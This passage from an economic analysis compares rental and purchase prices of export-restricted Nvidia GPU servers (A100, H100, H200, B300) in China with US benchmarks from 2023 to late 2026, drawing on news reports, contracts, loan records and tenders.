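H100 rents offer a partial test of this last explanation, because the US government never approved the H100 for sale in China. If legal imports from before the ban were the main reason for low A100 rents, H100 rents should have stayed above the American level. (The test is not a clean one. Nvidia legally sold the H800, which does much of the same work, for part of 2023.)

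### 2025: more servers than customers

By March 2025, the monthly rent for an H100 server had fallen from about 180,000 yuan to 75,000, or $1.77 per GPU-hour. Xiao Li, a former real estate contractor who had moved into data centers in 2023, told MIT Technology Review that everyone seemed to be selling and there were few buyers. TechSpot reports that two projects he knew of were struggling to attract further investment and that their managers were selling surplus GPUs.

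Developers built many of the new data centers in remote areas where power is cheap. According to EMARKETER, these sites were too far from the main AI hubs for inference, where users notice a delay. Their servers can still train models but are of little use to a company that wants to run a chatbot. Many builders had no experience with AI, and local officials, facing a slump in real estate, wanted prestigious projects quickly.

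The Chinese quote of $1.77 was 25 to 42 percent below the American level, a discount much like the one on the A100. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) reports that an H100 index from Silicon Data, a company that compiles rental prices, stood at $3.06 in September 2024 and $2.36 in June 2025. One-year contracts were cheaper. SemiAnalysis gave a range of $2.15 to $2.45 for the third quarter of 2024, and by October 2025 the price had fallen to $1.70. If the Chinese quote was for a long lease, it was somewhere between 28 percent below and 4 percent above the American price.

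Rents were falling outside China as well. Cheah reported that H100 rents had dropped from $8 to $2 an hour by October 2024. He attributed the drop to companies reselling reserved capacity, customers fine-tuning open models instead of training their own, and fewer new companies building large models from scratch. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) called GPU rentals a buyers' market, especially for Hopper chips, on the same day that MIT Technology Review published its investigation. According to an insider in KrASIA's *Nvidia GPU rentals drop sharply, but experts say no cause for panic*, many AI companies also preferred to wait for Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell system, because it was expected to provide computing at a lower unit cost than the H100.

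This evidence supports a narrower version of the Financial Times' inference. H100s could reach China only by diversion, and enough of them arrived, alongside the legal H800s, that in early 2025 a Chinese company could rent one for about the American price or less. The controls were not making H100s scarce for ordinary customers. But meeting weak demand takes far fewer chips than meeting strong demand, so the low rental price is little guide to whether the same channels could have supplied enough chips in a boom.

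### April 2026: the 190,000-yuan quote

The price of one-year H100 contracts in the United States rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although most observers had expected it to keep falling. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the increase to demand from AI agents, image and video generators and open models, and to a jump in memory prices, which made new servers more expensive. When the firm looked for just 64 Hopper chips, half the providers it asked had none left.

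At the end of April, Reuters reported, in a story carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, that rents for B300 servers in China had reached as much as 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. Dividing by 730 hours and eight chips gives 32.5 yuan per GPU-hour. That is $4.65 at Reuters' implied rate of 7 yuan to the dollar, or $4.86 at 6.7 yuan, roughly the rate 财经杂志 used in October. About $4.7 is close enough, since the quoted rent was a maximum.

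This rent looks fairly ordinary compared with American rents, although The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026) presented it as a sign of extreme scarcity. Nebius, an Amsterdam-based cloud company with large American customers, charged about $6.10 for a B300 on demand before it raised its prices in May, according to 赵's *GPU云服务掀涨价潮*. The Chinese rent was 23 percent lower, but it required a year's commitment. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives $3.68 for the B200 in April, combining short rentals with longer contracts. The Chinese rent was 28 percent higher than that, but the B300 is a better chip.

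A rough adjustment for chip model and contract length makes the comparison fairer. Nebius later charged about 10 percent more for a B300 than for a B200, so the equivalent B300 price in the SemiAnalysis index would be about $4.05. In March, one-year H100 contracts cost about a sixth less than the composite price for the same chip. If the same was true of the B300, a one-year American contract would have cost about $3.40. The Chinese premium was about 15 percent over the $4.05 price and just under 40 percent over the $3.40 price. Both premiums depend on ratios from other chips or other months, and could easily be off by 10 percentage points or more.

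The comparison also depends on the month. On May 30 the B200 reached a record $6.11 an hour on Ornn, a platform that publishes GPU rents, according to TechNews 科技新報's *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026). The April quote from China would look heavily discounted against that price, although some of the jump from $3.68 comes from switching indexes.

### Why rents stayed close when server prices did not

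Server prices differed much more between China and the United States than rents did. Reuters' sources put the price of a B300 server at about 7 million yuan in China and $550,000 in the United States, a premium of 82 percent.

The timing of purchases explains much of this. The same server had cost about 4 million yuan in China in late 2025. Before running costs, a rent of 190,000 yuan a month repays 4 million yuan in 21 months and 7 million in 37. An American owner who paid $550,000 and earned $3.40 to $4.05 per GPU-hour around the clock would need 23 to 28 months. The Chinese rent in April was therefore roughly in line with server prices from the previous winter. Owners who had bought at those prices were competing for the same customers as owners who had just paid 7 million yuan, so the recent buyers could not charge more to cover their higher purchase price.

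Chinese companies could also rent B300s in Malaysia and elsewhere without breaking US rules, which limited rents in Shanghai. Buyers who paid 7 million yuan for a server may have been counting on a rise in its resale price as well as on rent. 财经杂志 reported quotes above 17 million yuan by October. A server bought in April had therefore gained about 10 million yuan on paper in six months, almost nine times the 1.14 million it could have earned in rent.

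Rents should have risen faster than server prices, because two groups of Chinese technology companies had reason to rent instead of buy. Many did not want Nvidia hardware on their books because they feared US sanctions, Reuters' sources said, and others could no longer afford to buy. This suggests that rents in April had not yet caught up with server prices.

### Summer and autumn 2026: rents lag behind hardware

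Rents were slow to catch up with the cost of high-end chips, according to people in the business whom 高泽 (2026) interviewed for the Chinese business outlet 豹变 in *AI淘金潮下，算力租赁到底有多赚钱？*. 王岩, who runs the computing division of a Sichuan company that serves university researchers, put his profit margin at about 30 percent on conventional supercomputing but only 5 to 10 percent on GPUs, because chip costs had soared and rents had not kept pace. He said the people making money were investors who had bought servers cheaply in 2024 and 2025. They had planned to recover their investment in three to five years and now expected to do so in about two.

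Long leases are one reason rents lag behind server prices. Owners of high-end training chips typically demand contracts of one to three years, so a rent agreed in April 2026 still applies the following March. Server prices are not fixed in this way. *B300半年涨三倍* (陈悦琳, 2026) reports that by August 2026, sellers of B300 servers had gone from changing their prices weekly to daily.

Official figures are consistent with this. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, put the country's computing rental market at 68 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, up 62 percent from a year earlier. 高泽 also reports that demand for AI computing grew by 417 percent and supply by 128 percent over the same period. Old contracts at old prices would explain why rental revenue grew more slowly than supply in such a tight market, although the supply figure may include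 servers that companies keep for their own use.

高泽 also reports that a dealer, under the pseudonym ian, charged Chinese customers up to 105,000 yuan a month for an H200 server, or 18 yuan ($2.68) per GPU-hour. Nebius charged $4.50 per GPU-hour on demand at the time. Even if a long lease cut the Nebius price by a fifth, to $3.60, the dealer's price would be about a quarter lower.

The low price has at least two possible explanations apart from a good supply of H200s. The server may not have been in China. ian's company is based in Melbourne and has put $11 million into Kuala Lumpur alone, though it also supplies hardware to a Chinese data center operator. ian also prefers a long, steady lease to a short one at a higher rent, because banks lend against the long lease and he can use the loan to buy more chips. He likes large game companies, which are not sensitive to price, and turns away AI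 start-ups with a few dozen employees. The 105,000 yuan is therefore a price for a tenant who is sure to pay. A small start-up might have to pay more, or might not find a server at all.

With the H200, the quotes for rented servers form this series:

| Date | Server | Yuan per month | Dollars per GPU-hour | US or international benchmark | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, probably 2023–24 | H100 | about 180,000 | 4.28 | 2.65–3.30, one-year contract | +30% to +62% |
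| September 2024 | A100, small clouds | about 31,000 | 0.75 | 1.25, small clouds | −40% |
| March 2025 | H100 | 75,000 | 1.77 | 1.70–2.45, one-year contract | −28% to +4% |
| April 2026 | B300 | up to 190,000 | 4.7 | 3.40–4.05, adjusted | +16% to +38% |
| September 2026 | H200, possibly offshore | up to 105,000 | 2.68 | 3.60–4.50, on demand with and without a discount | −40% to −26% |

The H100 at its peak and the B300 in 2026 rented for more in China than in America, and each was the newest chip available in China at the time. Older chips rented for about the American price or less. Five quotes are too few to establish a pattern, but there is a plausible explanation for this one. Older chips have accumulated in China for years, some of them legally, and their owners have few customers elsewhere, while a new generation starts with no existing stock and arrives only by diversion. If the pattern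 holds, a single average premium for "Nvidia chips in China" would mostly reflect the mix of old and new chips in the sample.

Rents outside China kept rising into the autumn. On October 1 Nebius raised its on-demand price for the B300 from $7.85 to $9.50, 56 percent more than before May, and for the H100 from $3.85 to $4.50. 中财网's *Nebius二次提价17%-21% 算力租赁价格中枢上移* (2026) cites analysts who saw rents rising in China too, where 行云科技, a listed company, had raised the value of one computing contract by more than 200 percent. That increase may not reflect higher rents, because a contract's value also goes up when the customer orders more servers.

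### November and December 2026

In November, rents rose in China and fell in the United States. Chinese B300 rents rose nearly 10 percent from the middle of the month, the South China Morning Post reported. At the time, according to Downing, China was running short of both Nvidia computing it could rent abroad and compliant chips it could buy. In the United States, the Liquid Compute index fell, and so did contract rents for the B300 and the GB300, a related system. Those contract rents dropped 10 percent over the month, according to SemiAnalysis figures in 金融界's *SemiAnalysis称英伟达B300、GB300租赁合同价11月环比降10%* (2026). Many of those contracts had never before fallen in price from one month to the next.

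The Chinese figure gives only the change in rents, so it can't be used to work out how far Chinese rents now exceed American ones. An American 12-month B200 contract cost 22 percent more in November than in May, according to Silicon Data figures in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. If Chinese rents had risen by the same 22 percent from the April quote, a B300 server would have cost about 232,000 yuan a month, or $5.92 per GPU-hour. A rent well above that would suggest a shortage specific to China.

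Large customers rent B300s inside China. Bloomberg obtained documents showing that Moonshot AI had signed a deal to rent 32 B300 servers (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*), although Moonshot disputes the documents.

The American average may also combine two markets moving in opposite directions. Responding to the SemiAnalysis figures, Elon Musk argued that rents were still rising sharply for large clusters with fast connections but falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs with modest networking. Musk has a stake in these prices, since his company SpaceX was urgently looking for GB300s to rent and also rents out its own capacity. Most Chinese quotes are for one server or a few dozen, so if he is right, the right comparison is with American rents for smaller clusters. The premium on those servers would then have grown by more than the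 average American contract suggests.

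## Purchase prices of restricted servers and the rents they imply

Journalists report sale prices for restricted servers more often than rental prices. In the second half of 2026, a new price for the B300 server appeared roughly once a month, so readers can track the cost of bringing one more server into China. Nearly all of these prices are quotes, some from unverified sellers. The conversions below use 7.1 yuan to the dollar for 2025, 7 for April 2026, 6.8 for June and 6.7 after that.

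### Premiums before 2026

In June 2023, two vendors in a Shenzhen electronics market offered A100s at $20,000 each, double the usual price, according to Reuters' *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips* (2023). A Hong Kong start-up that wanted two to four cards got a similar quote of HK$150,000 ($19,150) each, without warranty or support. All ten vendors who spoke to Reuters said they could easily get small numbers of A100s, but only one could get H100s.

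Much of that premium probably came from the worldwide surge in demand for GPUs that ChatGPT had set off. Charlie Chai, a Shanghai analyst, told Reuters that premiums could collapse once Chinese AI start-ups started leaving the market. By September 2024 sellers were asking only slightly more for an A100 than it cost abroad, although the US government had tightened its controls in the meantime.

*Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels*, by Lee and Li, cites a July 2025 Financial Times investigation that found eight-GPU B200 servers selling for 3 to 3.5 million yuan, 50 percent above standard pricing. Supply was plentiful at the time. The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* quotes a distributor who compared the trade to a seafood market and said, "There's no shortage."

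If he was right, scarcity rent was small, and the premium consisted mostly of tax, margins and compensation for risk. If the price included China's 13 percent VAT, the premium without the tax was 33 percent. That would cover the loss of one server in four but leave nothing for profit or the risk of prison, so smugglers were probably losing less than a quarter of their servers.

Late in 2025 a B300 server cost about 4 million yuan in China and $500,000 in the United States, according to the Reuters report in The Standard. That is a premium of 13 percent, the same as China's VAT rate, so a Chinese company that could reclaim the tax may have paid about the American price for the restricted server. The Financial Times, as quoted in OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market*, puts the US price at about $400,000, which would make the premium 41 percent.

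### The B300 in 2026

At the end of April, Pan, Mo and Chen of Reuters reported that the price had reached 7 million yuan. Traders told the Financial Times that it was above 8 million by June, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. It rose most steeply after that, and by late November sellers were asking up to $3.4 million, or about 22.8 million yuan, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026). The Taiwanese report by 方 put the figure at $3 million.

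| Date | Hardware | Price in China | US price | Premium | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | A100 card | 143,000 yuan ($20,000) | $10,000 | +100% | Reuters |
| July 2025 | B200 server | 3–3.5 million yuan | $280,000–325,000 | +50% | Lee and Li |
| Late 2025 | B300 server | 4 million yuan | $500,000 | +13% | The Standard |
| April 2026 | B300 server | 7 million yuan | $550,000 | +82% | The Standard |
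| June 2026 | B300 server | over 8 million yuan | $400,000–550,000 | +114% to +194% | Tom's Hardware |
| Early August 2026 | B300 server | over 12 million yuan | $550,000 | +226% | 陈悦琳 |
| September 2026 | B300 server | over 15 million yuan | $550,000 | +307% | 财经杂志 |
| October 10, 2026 | B300 server | over 17 million yuan | $550,000 | +361% | 财经杂志 |
| Early November 2026 | B300 server | 18.8 million yuan ($2.8 million) | $550,000 | +409% | Downing |
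| Late November 2026 | B300 server | up to 22.8 million yuan ($3.4 million) | $570,000–680,000 | +400% to +500% | Ferreira |

(The B200's US price is worked back from the 50 percent markup. The last US price is worked back from Ferreira's statement that the Chinese price was five to six times the American one.)

Nearly four-fifths of the increase since late 2025 came after June, so events in the spring alone do not explain most of it.

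### How much of the rise was worldwide

Servers also became more expensive outside China in 2026, mainly because memory prices rose. The research firm TrendForce expected contract prices for server memory to rise about 270 percent over the year, after rising 64 percent in the second half of 2025, according to 冀 (2026), in *最高45%！AI服务器签约后还要涨价，算力争夺战正在改写采购规则*. Some manufacturers reportedly asked customers who had ordered months earlier to pay 25 to 45 percent more.

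One such dispute reached the Irish High Court. XTX Markets, a British trading firm, had agreed to buy 1,680 Nvidia servers from Dell for about $549 million, and says it paid another $5 million to fix the price. Dell then asked for $62 to $70 million more. The original price was about $327,000 per server, but the chip is not named, so this figure can't serve as a B300 benchmark.

Nvidia's large customers have been told to expect further price increases of over 15 percent on servers delivered from early 2027, according to *英伟达AI服务器将涨价15%！1GW数据中心成本激增50亿美元* (衡宇, 2026).

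Using a fixed US price of $550,000 therefore overstates the autumn premiums, but only modestly. If the American price had risen by the full 45 percent, to about $800,000, a $3.4 million server would still carry a premium of 326 percent, or 277 percent with VAT also removed. The price in China rose by about $2.8 million between late 2025 and late November 2026, while the American price rose by at most $180,000, according to the figures in the table. Costs that buyers everywhere faced can therefore explain only about 6 percent of the Chinese increase.

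### Why the price of a five-year-old chip matters

Servers built on the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 by June 2026, according to the same traders. Old computers normally get cheaper. At a depreciation rate of 25 percent a year, a 200,000-yuan server would have been worth about 173,000 yuan six months later, so the highest price was roughly 3.5 times what an owner would have expected. (The typical increase was probably smaller, because 600,000 yuan was the top of the range.)

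The A100's price is useful because it includes little compensation for risk. Smugglers have to get a new B300 past customs and investigators, so a higher price could reflect either more risk or more demand. Most A100s for sale were presumably already in China, so tougher enforcement at foreign ports does not make them riskier to sell. If their price triples, scarcity is the most likely reason.

Enforcement can still affect the price indirectly, because companies that can't find or afford a B300 look for the next best alternative. Relative prices fit this explanation. By the 16-bit speeds that niyunsheng lists, a B300 is as fast as about 7.2 A100s. In late 2025 that much A100 capacity cost 1.44 million yuan, 36 percent of the price of a B300. By June it cost up to 4.3 million yuan, or 54 percent of the B300's price at that time. Buyers were paying relatively more for the older chips, even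 though these take up more space and use more electricity for the same work.

Part of the increase may also come from the ordinary memory in an A100 server. Each server contains a lot of it, and it became much more valuable over the same months. Estimating how much this added would require a breakdown of what sellers were offering, which is not available.

The smallest buyers faced a similar increase. Start-ups run language models on the RTX 6000 Pro, a restricted workstation card with 96 GB of memory. Its price rose from about 50,000 yuan in January to as much as 130,000, according to Thubron in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*.

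High prices also make it worth repairing old hardware. About a dozen workshops in Shenzhen repair A100s and H100s for up to $2,800 a card, Notebookcheck reports. Assuming eight GPUs per server, the late-2025 price came to about $3,500 per A100. Few owners would have paid $2,800 to fix one then, but most would at the June price of up to $11,000. Repairs can't add many chips to the market, but they make the old stock shrink more slowly.

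### What a B300 owner would have to charge

The calculations below use the implied-rent formula and assume 10 percent interest, 25 percent annual depreciation, running costs of $50,000 a year and a tenant who pays for every hour.

An American server gives a quick check on these assumptions. At $550,000 its implied rent is $3.46 per GPU-hour, close to the $3.40 to $4.05 estimated for American B300 rents in April. For China the results are:

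| Date | Server price | Implied rent per GPU-hour | Actual rent per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | $1.0 million | $5.71 | up to about $4.70 |
| June 2026 | $1.18 million | $6.59 | at or above US rents, so perhaps $5.60 or more |
| August 2026 | $1.79 million | $9.65 | $9.63, if Moonshot's reported contract runs for three years |
| Late November 2026 | $3.4 million | $17.69 | no published figure |

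In April, the highest reported rent covered about 82 percent of the costs of someone who had just bought a server. An owner who had paid 4 million yuan a few months earlier needed only $3.53 to break even, and earned a third more than that at the same rent.

The June figure is rougher. Tom's Hardware reports that a Financial Times survey found GPU rents in China matched or exceeded US rents, reversing the earlier discount. A B200 rented for about $5.10 an hour that month, according to 中财网's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026), and a B300 usually rents for about 10 percent more, or roughly $5.60. A Chinese rent at that level would have covered 85 percent of a new buyer's costs, about the same share as in April.

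The August rent comes from Moonshot AI's disputed deal for 32 B300 servers. Stan gives the value of the rental as 432 million yuan, or about $2 million per server, but not its length. That makes a large difference:

- One year: $28.90 per GPU-hour
- Two years: $14.45
- Three years: $9.63
- Five years: $5.78

A one-year contract is hard to believe, because the tenant would have paid more than the servers were worth. A three-year contract is within the usual range for high-end chips in China, and would put the rent almost exactly at the implied rent and 23 percent above Nebius's on-demand price at the time. In that case, offshore rental did not hold down this customer's rent, perhaps because the customer could not get enough capacity abroad.

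Bloomberg estimated that the deal cost about 350 percent more than the going rate in the United States, which implies a US rate of $450,000 per server. Over three years, that is $2.14 per GPU-hour, less than a one-year contract for the much weaker H100 cost in March. If the deal runs that long, $450,000 looks more like the US price of buying a B300 server than of renting one, so the 350 percent is a shaky estimate of the rental premium.

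By late November the implied rent was $17.69, nearly twice the $9.50 that Nebius charged for a B300 on demand. If Chinese rents had kept pace with American one-year contracts since April, they would have been about $5.92, a third of what a new buyer needed. The true rent could be much higher than $5.92, but it would have to be extraordinarily high for someone paying $3.4 million to recover the money from rent alone at a normal rate of depreciation.

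### Why buyers paid more than rents could justify

Solving the formula for depreciation, with the rent as given, shows what these buyers were counting on. In April, a buyer who received $4.70 an hour broke even if the server lost 18 percent of its value a year, which is optimistic but not absurd. In late November, a buyer who received $9.50 broke even only if the server lost no more than 8 percent a year, and one who received $5.92 broke even only if it lost less than 1 percent.

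Computers don't normally hold their value like that, so anyone buying servers at these prices to rent out was betting on continued scarcity. The bet had paid off for everyone who bought earlier in the year, but buyers could lose heavily if Washington allowed Blackwell sales. Suppose a buyer pays $3.4 million for a server, rents it out at $9.50 an hour per GPU for two years, and then sells it for only $300,000 because new ones are legal. The rent brings in $1.23 million after running costs, so the buyer loses more than half the purchase price, before interest.

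Contract length accounts for some of the gap between implied and actual rents. American B200 rents rose 28 percent on the spot market between May and November, but 22 percent on 12-month contracts and 14 percent on 24-month contracts, according to Silicon Data figures in 钛媒体. Customers who expect prices to fall will pay more for a GPU now but won't commit to that price for two years. If Chinese tenants think the same way, an owner will struggle to get both a high rent and a long lease.

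Spot prices also overstate what buyers pay for servers when they order ahead. In early August, a B300 for delivery in Shenzhen in 8 to 12 weeks cost $1.35 million, or about 9.06 million yuan, according to a supplier interviewed by 财经杂志. The spot price was over 12 million yuan. By September 8, the forward price was 10.3 million yuan for delivery in 4 to 8 weeks, while spot quotes that month passed 15 million. Ordering ahead could save a company a quarter to a third, provided that the seller delivered. The implied rent was $8.39 at the September forward price, compared with $11.89 at the spot price.

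That discount partly reflects the risk of default. The September contract set the penalty for late delivery at only 5 percent of the contract value, about 515,000 yuan per server, while spot prices rose by about 2 million yuan over the following month. Some sellers also used the shortage of immediate stock to sell forward contracts. A broker in Shenzhen found one owner who would sell a single server only if the buyer also ordered eight for later delivery. In such a deal, the price of the first server alone is a poor guide to the market price.

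Many buyers don't plan to rent their servers out. A company that runs its own AI models weighs the price of a server against what it can earn from its users or lose by falling behind a competitor. 陈悦琳 reports that a large technology company in eastern China was trying to buy perhaps more than 10,000 B300 servers in the summer, and told some suppliers to restrict how much they sold to a rival. Such demand can push purchase prices far above what rental income would support.

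Other large companies want to keep restricted hardware off their books, and many arrange for another company to own the servers, according to The Next Web. This should raise rents relative to purchase prices, because the owner on paper takes on the risk of US sanctions and will want to be paid for it. That makes the gap between implied and actual rents in the spring harder to explain, but it could help explain why Moonshot's reported rent was so much higher than the April quotes. Such contracts are private, so the highest rents in China may never appear in a published quote.

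### The cost of new servers and the cost of old ones

The purchase prices are good evidence that new supply became much more expensive in 2026. Quotes from different sellers, reported by different outlets, all rose, and no reasonable choice of exchange rate, tax treatment or US benchmark eliminates the increase. The prices are much worse evidence of what Chinese AI companies pay for computing power on average, because most of the installed chips were bought earlier.

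Suppose, for illustration, that a cloud company bought 100 B300 servers at 4 million yuan each in late 2025, 50 at 7 million each in April and 10 at 17 million each in October. It paid 920 million yuan for 160 servers, or 5.75 million each, about a third of the October price. If it also owns A100s and H20s from earlier years, its average cost has risen even less. A competitor that owned no servers before October would have had to pay 17 million for each one.

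Higher resale prices also make old servers more expensive for their owners to use, because an owner who keeps running an A100 server gives up the chance to sell it for 600,000 yuan. But if another Chinese company buys the server, the higher price moves wealth from one Chinese company to another without making China as a whole poorer. Part of the premium on a newly imported B300, however, goes to suppliers and intermediaries abroad.

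## Contracts, loan papers and court records

Unlike a seller's quote, a signed contract shows what a customer agreed to pay. It also usually states the rental period, the quantity and the tax, which most quotes leave out. Only a few contracts for restricted GPUs have become public, mostly through loan registries, stock exchange announcements, procurement websites and American courts.

### The Moonshot AI papers

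The report that Moonshot AI rented 32 B300 servers is based on two financing contracts dated August 4, 2026. According to Bangkokbiznews' *กำแพงชิปสหรัฐ ‘มีรอยรั่ว’* (2026), a Thai account of Bloomberg's investigation, the parties were Beijing Zhongguancun Bank and Lingmeixin, the Beijing company that owns the servers. Lingmeixin, which describes itself on its website as a distributor of DJI drones, bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, including the spirit Maotai. It borrowed 200 million yuan ($30 million) to pay for them and keeps them in Qingyang, a computing hub in western China. Stan reports that Lingmeixin offered the bank the servers and its 432 million yuan contract with Moonshot as security.

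Moonshot says that the documents are inaccurate, that it has no business relationship with Lingmeixin and that it neither took part in the financing nor approved it. After Bloomberg asked for comment on November 3, Moonshot's name disappeared from the records in the official Chinese database. Someone may have corrected a false entry or hidden a true one. If the documents name a false tenant, they may also state a false rent, because a well-known tenant and a high rent both help a borrower get a larger loan.

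Neither account gives the length of the lease, and without it nobody can work out the rental premium. The contract comes to about $2 million per server, or $253,000 per GPU. The table compares the possible rents with two American prices. One is the $7.85 that Nebius charged for a B300 on demand that August. The other is about $3.69, which follows from a report by BTW Media that the cloud company QumulusAI signed three-year subscriptions worth more than $124 million for 1,280 GPUs. (Those GPUs may not be B300s.)

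| Length of lease | Rent per GPU-hour | Against $7.85, on demand | Against $3.69, three-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $28.90 | +268% | +683% |
| Two years | $14.45 | +84% | +292% |
| Three years | $9.63 | +23% | +161% |
| Five years | $5.78 | −26% | +57% |

Bloomberg's figure of a 350 percent rental premium is right only if the lease lasted about 10 months, compared with the on-demand price, or about 21 months, compared with the three-year price. In either case, Moonshot would have paid 13.5 million yuan per server in under two years, when sellers in Shenzhen were asking a little over 12 million yuan to sell one outright.

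### A rent or a resale value

The 432 million yuan may be a purchase price rather than a rent. Bangkokbiznews gives 13.5 million yuan as the average value of each server and compares it with the American market price. If so, Bloomberg compared Chinese and American purchase prices for a server, and the published figures include no rent.

The numbers fit this reading well. The 13.5 million yuan falls between the asking prices of early August and September. Bloomberg's comparison implies a U.S. price of $450,000, an ordinary purchase price for a B300 server there. If Bloomberg meant three and a half times the American price, not 350 percent more, the implied price is $579,000, slightly above the usual $550,000.

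The numbers also fit a long lease. On the day of the Lingmeixin loan, a subsidiary of the listed company Bee Helper announced that it would buy servers and networking equipment for 3.062 billion yuan and had signed a computing service contract worth 4.608 billion (Zhitong Finance, *Bee Helper (301382.SZ) subsidiary signs 3,062 billion yuan computing power server purchase*, 2026). If the service runs on those servers, the total rent is 1.5 times the cost of the hardware. At the same ratio, a rent of 13.5 million yuan per server implies a purchase price of 8.97 million, close to the 9.06 million one supplier was quoting at the time for delivery in 8 to 12 weeks. The bank's loan would then have covered about 70 percent of the purchase, a normal share for a secured loan.

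Five years would be a plausible length for such a lease, since a subsidiary of another listed company signed a five-year contract worth 3.195 billion yuan that same week (Zhitong Finance, *Gaole Co., Ltd. (002348.SZ) subsidiary signs 3.195 billion yuan computing power service*, 2026). Over five years, Moonshot would pay $5.78 per GPU-hour, a substantial premium over the QumulusAI price but far below 350 percent.

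Moonshot's dealings abroad also make a very high rent less likely. It dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center after the US government announced the remote access rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. If Moonshot could already rent abroad in August, it had little reason to pay $14 or $29 an hour in Qingyang, unless it needed more chips than it could get abroad or had to keep some data in China.

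Tencent's contracts give a rough idea of the offshore price. The Financial Times, as quoted by Wccftech, reported that the Japanese company Datasection had contracts worth more than $1.2 billion for a significant portion of its 15,000 Blackwell chips, and that Tencent was the customer behind them. That works out to at least $80,000 per chip, or $160,000 if Tencent rents only half of them. Moonshot's $253,000 per chip is 1.6 to 3.2 times as much, although the leases may differ in length.

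The bank loan, which comes to 6.25 million yuan (about $940,000) per server, is more informative than the disputed rent. Banks rarely lend more than the collateral is worth, so this bank apparently thought a B300 server in China and its rental contract were together worth at least 70 percent more than the $550,000 American price. That minimum holds whether the 432 million yuan is a rent or a valuation.

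### Announcements by listed companies

Chinese companies have announced rental contracts far larger than Moonshot's. Yicai's *China's Hec Tech Pens Second Big AI Computing Services Deal* (2026) reports one worth 10 to 12 billion yuan. The supplier, a unit of the materials company Hec Technology, had existed only since April, and this was its second large deal within a month. It will buy and install servers to the client's specifications, then operate and maintain them. Because the total covers years of staff and maintenance as well as chips, it is of little use for estimating rent without the number of machines. The Gaole contract, worth 3.195 billion yuan over five years, has the same problem. Its 639 million yuan a year could pay for a few hundred expensive servers or many more cheap ones.

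Xingyun Technology's *Announcement on Signing Major Contract and Framework Agreement* is more useful because it includes a quantity. In August 2026 the company (行云科技) agreed to pay a state-owned supplier 299.57 million yuan for 32 sets of GPU computing services, and signed a framework agreement for another 128. Each set costs 9.36 million yuan, about $1.4 million. If a set is an eight-GPU server, the rent is $6.65 per GPU-hour over a three-year term or $3.99 over a five-year term.

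Xingyun rents and sells computing power to others, so this is closer to a wholesale price. It is 31 percent below the Moonshot figure for the same number of machines. Part of that gap could be the margin of the company that deals with the final customer, but differences in the chips and the length of service could just as easily explain it.

### A research institute's monthly bill

A much smaller contract gives the clearest rent. In SIAT's *人工智能算力技术服务合同* (2025), the Shenzhen Institute of Advanced Technology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, rented five servers from a Beijing company for about a month in autumn 2025. The bill was 333,454 yuan, including 6 percent VAT:

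| Item | Quantity | Monthly price | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-GPU H200 server with 5 TB of storage | 4 | 74,900 yuan each | 299,600 yuan |
| Eight-GPU A800 server | 1, for 29 days | 25,500 yuan | 23,854 yuan |
| Shared storage | 20 TB | 500 yuan per TB | 10,000 yuan |

Over a 31-day month, the H200 works out at $1.77 per GPU-hour and the A800 at $0.60. Without the tax, the H200 cost $1.67.

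One-year contracts for the weaker H100 were $1.70 an hour in the United States that October. Nebius later charged about 17 percent more for an H200 than for an H100, which would put an American one-year H200 contract at roughly $1.99 an hour. The institute paid 11 percent less than that with tax and 16 percent less without it, even though it committed for only one month and one-month contracts normally cost more per hour than one-year contracts. The discount in the quotes from 2024 and early 2025 was therefore probably real, and it had lasted into the autumn.

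The price is low even though the service terms are strong. The supplier provides support around the clock and compensates the institute with three times the lost hours if a server is available less than 99.5 percent of the time. The institute pays after testing the servers, and can cancel and collect a 20 percent penalty if delivery is more than 15 days late. Buyers of B300 servers a year later had far weaker protection.

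US rules barred the H200 from China when the institute signed. The contract requires the supplier to use its own data center but doesn't name the location, so the chips could have been outside China. It also lets the institute resell the capacity to third parties without checking who they are. US rules now require offshore data centers to do such screening.

An A100 server reportedly sold for about 200,000 yuan in late 2025. At 25,500 yuan a month, the similar A800 server in the contract would have earned that much in about eight months, before running costs. That is suspiciously fast, so the reported sale price may be for a more basic machine, or owners who rent by the month may have long gaps between customers.

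In September 2026 a dealer charged up to 105,000 yuan to rent out the H200, 40 percent more than the institute's rent. The price of one-year H100 contracts in America rose 38 percent between October 2025 and March 2026 alone. H200 rents for Chinese customers thus seem to have risen no faster than comparable American rents, although the dealer's price was probably for a much longer lease.

Public tenders set a ceiling on the purchase price. 广西政府采购云平台's *G1-000578公开招标文件预公示内容* (2026) invites bids to supply a research center for traditional Chinese medicine in Guangxi with a system containing eight GPUs with 141 GB of memory each, plus a network switch, scheduling software and installation. The highest acceptable bid is 3.705 million yuan, or about $553,000. If these are H200s, an owner who paid the full amount and charged 105,000 yuan a month would need 35 months to recover it, before running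 costs. Under the same assumptions as for the B300, the implied rent is $3.47 per GPU-hour, and the dealer's $2.68 covers 77 percent of it. Recent buyers of H200s would therefore face a similar gap between costs and rents to the one that B300 buyers faced in April. (Nvidia also made an H20 with 141 GB of memory, so the specification alone doesn't settle which chip the center wants.)

### Servers pledged for loans

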